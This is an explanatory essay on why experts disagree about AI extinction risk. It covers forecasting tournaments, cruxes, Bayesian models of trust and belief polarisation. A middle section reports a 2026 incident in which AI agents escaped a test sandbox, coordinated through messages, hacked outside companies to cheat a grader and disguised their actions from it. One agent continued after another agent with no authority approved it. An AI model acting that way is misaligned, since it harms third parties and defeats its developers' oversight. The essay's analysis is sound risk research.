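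These are faults in models that people can still test and retrain. The claim that the same methods would fail on a superintelligence is an inference that nobody can test until such a system exists. But companies don't claim to have solved the problem. In its September report, OpenAI concedes that it hasn't yet found a safe route to full recursive self-improvement with aligned models. In July, the company had discovered that its own agents had broken into its research systems.

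### Competition and second chances

If a company delays a model it thinks might be dangerous, its rivals may carry on with theirs. Anthropic's institute writes that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, and that the company expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The institute thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because another would take the lead. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes a blunter version from Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that "I'd rather be a participant", having decided that advanced AI was coming whatever he did.

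Some people at the competing AI companies want development slowed and regulated. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Competition doesn't always prevent caution, since OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the July discovery. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers can see, because customers avoid products that damage their business. But they would have no such reason to fix a model that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending.

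Engineers usually learn from failure. When a server crashes, they find the cause, repair it and restart the machine. Safety researchers think this could stop working once an AI can prevent people from correcting it, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Many sceptics reply that weaker systems would fail first and give plenty of warning. The July incident was such a warning, and OpenAI responded to it. The two sides can't settle by experiment whether lessons from systems that people can switch off will still apply to one that they can't.

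### Three levels of worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They argue that present training methods can't aim a superintelligence precisely enough at human welfare, that a system indifferent to people would use the resources they need to live, and that developers would have to succeed on the first try. In the book's online material, they compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of any difficulty at 20%.

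Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that superintelligence would cause extinction requires every safeguard to fail. *Teaching Claude Why* reports some success in training, which is slight evidence against this, although they would reply that good behaviour in a weak model is little evidence of how a superintelligent one would behave.

Other people in the field expect things to go well but think disaster is a real possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next century, and Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a figure above 10%. If Anyone Builds It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance between 10% and 25%, but his estimate is for something going "quite catastrophically wrong", which could include disasters that people survive. Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg said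 "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, a range so wide that it mostly shows how uncertain he is.

People with estimates like these often hope that AI will help solve alignment. In one Anthropic experiment, teams of Claude agents studied how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. At best, the stronger model would do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap to that level in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. AI can evidently help when researchers know how to recognise a good answer, but pessimists expect that they won't know how to for the hardest alignment problems.

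Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who think alignment is manageable, put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1% in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They point out that most children grow up reasonably kind even though parents can't inspect or edit their brains. AI developers can read every number in a network, adjust all of them after a mistake and repeat a test thousands of times. This advantage helps explain why today's models are as helpful as they are. But developers can read the numbers without understanding them, and Lindsey's account suggests that they still can't adjust a model's character as freely as the essay implies.

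### Why act on a 10% belief?

Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, but may still build a career or a political campaign around preventing it, because people often act on much smaller risks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously within fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times as high.

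Those bridge figures draw on long experience of real bridges, while the 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but not to treat it as zero. An engineer who couldn't say whether a bridge had a 1% or a 30% chance of collapsing would keep it closed until somebody found out. The comparison is less helpful for judging the harm done by waiting, because a closed bridge is only a nuisance, while slowing AI might delay new medicines. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% may reasonably think that delay is not justified.

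Anthropic's institute points out that the systems rival countries use to check each other's compliance with arms treaties took decades to build. If AI needs similar systems, people who wait for proof of danger before they start building them may finish too late.

Researchers who believe in a 10% risk can still disagree about what to do. One may campaign for a worldwide halt while another takes a job at Anthropic, depending on whether they think having careful people among the leading developers makes AI development safer or just faster.

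## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

Two thoughtful people can know each other's arguments well and still give estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The best evidence for this is a study in which sceptics and people concerned about the risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. They also named events that would change their minds, and a few of these now seem to have happened.

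### Eight weeks of argument

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for concern.

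The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people who worked on AI safety or knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned participants. Everyone argued in an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

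| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
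| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Argument changed people's estimates even less than the first two rows suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why argument had so little effect.

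Both groups were about equally confident that AI would outthink people in nearly every field this century. The concerned group expected AI to take over humanity's role soon afterwards, but the sceptics expected this to take centuries more. Several sceptics considered their own risk estimates worryingly high, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The gap over a thousand years is small partly because the question was broader, counting cases where AI halved the population or made most people miserable. The study defined existential catastrophe as only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not have counted as one, though many safety researchers would call it an existential catastrophe.

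The study can't show how common either view is, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose 22 people who disagreed. The sceptics were also likely to be stubborn. All of them had taken part in the 2022 tournament and given extinction less than a 1% chance there, so anyone persuaded by the tournament's arguments had already been excluded.

### Which cruxes have resolved

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and forecast 37 of them, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

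A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate should rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, since a 10% chance of holding 1% already adds 0.1% to the average. A consistent sceptic must therefore expect that new evidence probably won't change their estimate much, which can look like closed-mindedness to the other side.

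Here are some of the cruxes, with the 2023 forecasts and the position in December 2026. Nobody has officially resolved them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous maths problems | 10% | 20% | Apparently yes |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power, for example by hacking | 30% | 5% | Arguably yes |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Not settled |
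| AI kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 3% | No |
| International agreements pause AI research for six months | 5% | 3% | No |

The list of maths problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician proved with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had thought such a solution more likely than the concerned participants did, but neither group expected it to change their risk estimates much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with such a solution and 0.10% without it, while the median concerned participant's would be 20% with it and about 24% without it. The proof therefore does little to resolve the disagreement among these 22 people.

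The second event is harder to judge. OpenAI quarantined one of its models in July 2026 after the model's agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and a strict judge might say that quarantining a model isn't the same as disabling it. If the event counts, the groups' own figures from 2023 imply that the median sceptic should now be at about 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%. Both would be more worried, and the gap between them would be wider in percentage points than when the study ended. (Participants had spent only about ten minutes on each of these questions, so the figures are rough.)

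The third event was one of the best cruxes in the study because it mattered to both groups. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether it happens would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics in this study deferred to their own circle much as critics say safety researchers do.

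### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

The sceptics in that study knew the arguments for concern, but most technical people have never spent 80 hours on them. In a survey published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the usual objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, with one group seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this.

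Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help. That would follow if people are unconcerned because they haven't met the arguments. But they may not have met the arguments because they are unconcerned. Someone who thinks AI takeover is absurd has little reason to read about it, just as most astronomers don't study astrology. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. People may also understand an idea without recognising the term for it. An engineer may know that a program built to finish a job could work around an attempt to stop it, but not that safety researchers have a name for this.

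Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity explains only a little of the low concern. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading a few alarming items changed people's ratings only slightly. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject were no less worried than the rest. A better test would be to teach the arguments to randomly chosen experts and compare them with a group taught something else.

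Field also found that 78% of the experts he surveyed agreed with a modest claim, that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who see AI as a controllable tool must therefore also think that someone needs to work on controlling it.

### Pace

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions about the near future had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, underestimated it more. They expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind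 reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Claims that progress had hit a wall have held up less well. In November 2024 Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains than AI companies had hoped for. The reports were probably right about larger training runs, but OpenAI had already begun training models to reason at length before answering, and progress continued by that route. In August 2025, after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Newport wrote a New Yorker essay called *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* The scores below show how much AI has improved since then.

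| Test | Early best score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, using tools |
| Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra achieved the FrontierMath result, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the other two, according to Anthropic. The comparisons are imperfect because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, has revised Tier 4 since its launch, and tools such as web search make the Last Exam easier. Neither could account for more than a small part of such large gains.

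Forecasters on the concerned side made the opposite mistake, predicting change too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. So the forecast was too early even for Anthropic, the company most likely to prove him right, and many other businesses are much further behind. A forecast of little change would still have been less accurate, because Claude wrote only a tiny share of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025.

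*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a bolder prediction. In its scenario, AI makes a leading company's research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026, outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The first step looks roughly right for Anthropic, given METR's estimate of the speed-up there, but wrong for Google DeepMind, which reported no significant speed-up. By November 2025 its authors expected the later steps to take longer, and their median dates for strong AGI were in the first half of the 2030s.

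Forecasts of rapid progress have so far been more accurate than forecasts of a stall, though the most dramatic forecasts have usually given dates that were too early. This record should make sceptics less confident that superintelligence is many decades away, but it is much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a good example. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but said "Claude far outpaced me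 near the finish line".

The proof shows that AI can contribute to original work at the highest level, at least with an expert's guidance. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only rearrange what people have written. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Lean catches every wrong step at once, an attempt uses only computing time, and no one was trying to stop Claude. A proof also has no effect on the world by itself. It contains no evidence about what a system this capable would try to do with access to money, machines and people, which we would need to know to judge the danger.

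### Generality

A superintelligence would have to excel at almost everything, so AI's uneven ability is a serious objection to claims that one is near. Models that help with research mathematics still fail some simple visual questions, and none has met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. Some sceptics in the 2023 study predicted a "long tail" of tasks that people would still have to do, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

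People concerned about these risks can answer that AI is much more general than it used to be. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could only play chess. Claude, a general-purpose model, writes software and answers questions about law and medicine. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers many kinds of freelance work, the best score has risen roughly sixteenfold in about a year.

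It is also unclear how general AI has to be before it is dangerous. An AI that could break into almost any computer might do enormous damage even if it couldn't run a restaurant. To kill everyone and survive afterwards, it would need much broader abilities, because running an economy without people takes practical skills that AI still lacks. AI's lack of generality is therefore a stronger argument against extinction than against disasters that most people would survive. The 2023 forecasts fit this. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the deaths of more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median forecast rose about eightfold, while the concerned group's rose by just over half.

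### Self-improvement

The sceptics expected AI to outthink people in nearly every field by 2100, but their dates imply that it would take at least another 350 years for AI to shape the future more than people do. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself quickly would find such a gap bizarre. Rosenberg and colleagues list the gap among the things they would like to understand better.

Forecasts of economic growth show the same disagreement. Participants in the study estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year by 2070, more than twice the growth in the best year since 1960. The median estimate was 43% among the concerned and 2% among sceptics. The concerned group found this the most informative of all the questions, but the answer may not be known until 2070.

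A more direct question was whether, by 2030, an AI would write a better AI programmer without being asked and use it without permission. The concerned gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 2%. Even if it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would only rise from 0.10% to 0.21%. Such a program might be a small improvement that leads to nothing further, and a sceptic who expects each further improvement to be harder would probably see it that way.

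The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. AI is speeding up some AI research, but the size of the effect is unclear. METR's figure for Anthropic suggests a gain, while Google DeepMind reports no significant one. Both results are compatible with either side's theory, because people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect AI to be a useful research tool, like the computer, both expect a modest speed-up at first. They disagree about whether it will keep growing.

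### Control and the July 2026 incident

Until July 2026, sceptics could fairly say that AI had resisted human control only in stories and staged tests. That month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' computers. Both sides thought the incident supported their view.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had put the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI had tried could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They also entered the systems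 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Early reports described a few models stealing an answer key. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), for example, described two models that had hacked Hugging Face to cheat. Investigations published in August described a larger and stranger incident. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most already had the answers they needed, but kept going because they believed the automatic marker would also check how they had got them. The attack gained them nothing because the marker didn't check this.

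The known damage was small. The agents obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the episode far from the worst kind of misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about.

Many technical people blamed OpenAI rather than its AI. Newport, writing soon after the news broke, called the real issue "OpenAI's sloppiness". He argued that such a system is meant to hack past restrictions, and that language models are known to produce odd plans, so it was reckless to let one act on them unsupervised. He also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about exactly this kind of accident. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security professor Alan Woodward said of the agent, "It's not gone rogue", and Joshua Saxe, a security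 specialist, thought OpenAI should have physically separated the test from other networks. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers found the attack noisy and its techniques old.

OpenAI's August account supports much of this criticism. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what that activity meant. They made repairs and restarted the tests. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It later found that giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the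 model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

Safety researchers saw the incident as an early example of the problem they had been describing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was "definitely rogue" in the sense that it did something its developers clearly hadn't intended. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators went further and wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. The comparison conveys alarm, but no one knows how far away a takeover is.

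The August findings weaken Newport's claim that nothing surprising happened. He had reason to expect an agent to attempt a strange plan, but not that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately would share discoveries and divide up the labour. Some recognised that they were going too far. One noted that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. The outside investigators also found that, in about 7% of the records they examined, agents had disguised what they were doing to fool the automatic marker, in a way that could also have misled a human reader.

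None of this required malice or consciousness, though sceptics often treat these as the point at issue. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes readers who dismissed the incident because AI has no intentions, or because they thought it was a marketing stunt. Neither the incident nor the boat-racing agent's behaviour required intentions. The marketing explanation is hard to believe, since few companies would break into a partner's systems for publicity.

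OpenAI lost the ability to restrain its agents for more than a week, mainly because it didn't know they needed restraining. It could still shut them down throughout, because they were running on computers it owned, and staff stopped the tests once they understood what was happening. This was a failure of containment, but it fell some way short of the permanent loss of control that safety researchers fear.

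Negligence and early loss of control are compatible explanations. People who warn about competition between AI companies expect some of them to cut corners, and an AI that is safe only when everyone is careful will eventually be handled by someone careless. The two sides disagree over whether ordinary care would be enough as models improve. The hundredfold reduction is good evidence that care helps a great deal with present models. But if the reduction applied evenly, it would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent's discovery could help all the others through the message board.

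### The burden of proof

The two groups in the 2023 study also began from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theories with many untested steps are usually wrong. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived on a continent and often drove its large mammals to extinction. Each side thinks its own starting point is the natural one, and that the other side therefore has to provide the evidence.

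Sceptics say many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned say many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five failures, each with an even chance, the risk is about 3% (0.5⁵). If survival requires five successes, each 90% likely, the chance of all five is about 59% (0.9⁵), which leaves a risk of about 41%. The risk is much higher in the second calculation even though each step will probably go well.

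The right calculation depends on whether a single failure is enough for disaster or other safeguards would still hold. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, and in July they weren't. The test's isolation failed, no one was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and staff had missed the early signs, all at one company that was hurrying to measure a powerful model. When safeguards share a weakness, multiplying their separate chances of failure underestimates the total risk.

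In software, whoever reports a bug has to show how to reproduce it, because developers would otherwise spend their time chasing faults that don't exist. Aircraft makers have the opposite burden and must show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers. Each rule makes sense in its own field. A false bug report wastes an afternoon and a missed bug usually means another update, but a missed fault in a plane can kill everyone on board.

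People who think of AI as ordinary software ask safety researchers for a reproducible failure, and the researchers have had one since July. It shows capable agents pursuing the wrong target and getting past their restrictions. These are early steps in the argument for extinction risk, but the last step can't be reproduced. Others compare AI to an aircraft and ask the companies to prove that it is safe, which nobody knows how to do for a system more capable than its testers.

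People who disagree about what the evidence proves can still agree about what to do. One participant in the 2023 study saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". That argument won't persuade someone who shares LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, and the next five years of evidence may not either.

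## How one decision can look sensible and irrational at once

People who disagree about the size of a risk will often disagree about whether a company's precaution makes sense. They can also come to disagree about whether the company is honest, even if they all reason correctly from the same facts. The two examples below show how, using invented figures.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the disaster it guards against would do 1,000 units of harm, and the precaution removes a tenth of the risk. Its expected benefit is the chance of the disaster × 0.1 × 1,000.

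| Chance of disaster without the precaution | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |

Suppose a precaution pays for itself only if the risk is above 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects a tenfold return and would think a company reckless to skip the precaution, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would think the company was wasting nine tenths of the money it spent on it. They can disagree this way even if they care equally about human life.

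The sceptic may be right that the company has overestimated the risk. But if its managers sincerely believe the risk is 10%, it is rational for them to take the precaution, and the sceptic's disagreement is with their estimate.

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about the precaution. A developer who loses access to a useful model might value that loss at 20 units, which makes the precaution worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. Or a rival might release a similar model a month later, so that the precaution removes only a thousandth of the risk and its expected benefit is 0.1 units even at a 10% risk.

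The Stanford economist Charles Jones did a calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over roughly the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%, and if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best policy is to spend nothing.

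Jones has to guess what the money would achieve, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces the risk of extinction. A sceptic can therefore accept his whole method and still want to spend very little.

### How a warning changes trust

In the second example, a firm withholds a new model and warns that it is dangerous. Outsiders don't know whether the model really is dangerous or whether the firm is sincere. They agree, however, on how likely each kind of firm would be to act this way:

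| | Dangerous model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere firm | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Insincere firm | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An insincere firm will usually sell a model even if it is dangerous. The firm may also decide that a frightening announcement is good advertising when its model is ordinary.

Before the announcement, two observers both have 50% trust in the firm, but one gives a 60% chance that the model is dangerous and the other gives 2%. To update, each takes every combination of firm and model and multiplies the chance of that kind of firm, the chance of that kind of model, and the chance that such a firm would withhold that kind of model.

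| | Concerned observer | Sceptical observer |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, dangerous | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Insincere, dangerous | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
| Sincere, ordinary | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0245 |
| Insincere, ordinary | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.245 |
| Total | 0.47 | 0.2815 |

Each observer then divides by their own total. For the concerned observer, the chance of danger is now (0.27 + 0.09) ÷ 0.47, or 77%, and trust in the firm is (0.27 + 0.01) ÷ 0.47, or 60%. For the sceptic, the chance of danger is (0.009 + 0.003) ÷ 0.2815, or 4%, and trust is (0.009 + 0.0245) ÷ 0.2815, or 12%.

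The warning made both observers think danger more likely, but it raised one's trust in the firm and nearly eliminated the other's. The sceptic had no grudge against the firm and made no error in reasoning. To someone who is almost sure that the model is ordinary, the warning looks like a trick, because an insincere firm is ten times as likely as a sincere one to withhold an ordinary model. With these figures, the warning raises the trust of anyone who initially put the probability of danger above about 43% and lowers everyone else's.

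The sceptic's conclusion depends heavily on the 0.5 in the bottom right of the first table. Withholding a model costs a firm sales, so an insincere firm might rarely do it. If the figure were 0.05, the sceptic would end up putting danger at 20% and trust at 55%. A warning is therefore more convincing when it would be expensive to fake. Much of the argument over Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview was about whether the company lost or gained by it.

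### What independent evidence can do

Suppose that outside experts test the model and get a result that is 20 times more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is not. The sceptic multiplies the two "dangerous" figures by 20, which makes them 0.18 and 0.06, and leaves the other two unchanged. The new total is 0.5095. The sceptic's estimate of danger rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.5095, or 47%, and trust rises to (0.18 + 0.0245) ÷ 0.5095, or 40%. The concerned observer's estimates become 98% for danger and 74% for trust.

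The experts tested only the model, but their result more than tripled the sceptic's trust in the firm, because the warning now looks more honest. A second independent result of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 95% and their trust in the firm to 71%, close to the concerned observer's 75%. Evidence in the other direction would also bring their levels of trust closer together. If the first test had given a result 20 times more likely for an ordinary model than for a dangerous one, the concerned observer's trust would have dropped to 18% and the sceptic's to 9%.

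This works only if the sceptic trusts the testers. Suppose the firm runs the test itself. A sincere firm would report an alarming result 80% of the time if the model was dangerous and 4% of the time if it was ordinary, while an insincere firm would report one 80% of the time either way. After an alarming report, the sceptic's estimate of danger rises only from 4.3% to 4.6%, and their trust in the firm falls from 12% to 4%. A company that answers doubts about its honesty by publishing more of its own alarming tests can make those doubts worse. Dan Kaminsky's private briefings on his DNS flaw worked better because the doubters could judge the evidence for themselves.

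*Scientific Polarization* (2017) models a community whose members discount evidence from people they disagree with. The community splits permanently if people who disagree enough ignore one another's evidence completely, but any split is temporary if they still influence each other even slightly. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a less hopeful result by Nielsen and Stewart, who showed that even ideal reasoners who see the same evidence may go on disagreeing.

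### When polarisation is rational

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that the same evidence can rationally push two people in opposite directions, which psychologists had long treated as an error. In one example, Smith and Jones leave a chess game half-finished. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

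Alice and Bob differ only in a background belief about who has which pieces. In the withheld model example, that belief is about how dangerous the model is. Jern and colleagues proved that such a belief can push people in opposite directions only if it affects what the evidence means. If two doctors agree on how likely a test result is for each disease, and nothing else affects the result, the result must move both towards the same diagnosis. Jern and colleagues also generated thousands of random cases that included a suitable background factor, and beliefs moved further apart in 5% to 12% of them.

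They also reinterpreted a 1991 study by Scott Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it was dangerous. The account is reassuring if you expect breakdowns and judge a plant by whether it contains them, but alarming if you think a safe plant shouldn't break down at all. Reactions to OpenAI's incident in July 2026 split in much the same way, with one side pointing to how little damage was done and the other to agents having escaped at all.

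Jern and colleagues then tested whether people reason like this. They gave 417 people a chart showing how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. In one version, one of the results pointed to a very rare disease, so the right response was to discount it and become more confident in the original diagnosis. Among participants also asked to choose the more believable result, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, people most often became less confident, which was wrong. So people respond to background beliefs in roughly the right way, but many still get the answer wrong.

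### How to tell when it isn't

The disease experiment deliberately used a dull subject. People care far more about whether AI will kill them or whether a company is lying to them, so they have more motive to reason badly about those questions. Dorst's *Why Rational People Polarize* lists the biases usually blamed, including the tendency to read mixed evidence as support for what one already thinks and to seek out arguments that confirm it.

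Dorst also points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard assumptions, polarising in a *predictable* direction is irrational, whatever a person's background beliefs. This follows from the averaging rule used in the crux forecasts. Because the sceptical observer's trust falls from 50% to 12% if the firm withholds the model, it has to rise if the firm releases the model as usual, to 65% with the figures above.

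People can use this to check their own reasoning. Some critics treat a company that withholds a model as dishonest and a company that releases one as greedy. If they lose trust in the company whatever it does, they aren't learning anything from its decisions. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, including the ones that land on black. People worried about AI risk can make the same mistake, for instance if they take bad behaviour in a test as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding something.

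Updating an estimate correctly doesn't justify the starting estimate, which needs its own reasons. An observer who began at 2% could cite a record of earlier warnings about models that turned out to be harmless, and one who began at 60% could cite evidence that this model can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

### Foolish or dishonest?

Rival groups tend to suspect each other's motives even when no calculation is involved. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked American Democrats and Republicans, Israelis and Palestinians why each side behaved as it did. All four groups thought their own side was moved more by love of its own people than by hatred of the other side, and that their opponents were moved more by hatred. In the last of the five studies, the researchers offered some of the Americans money for judging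 the other party accurately, and those participants rated it as slightly more motivated by love than by hate. People can apparently judge their opponents more fairly when they have a reason to try, although some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

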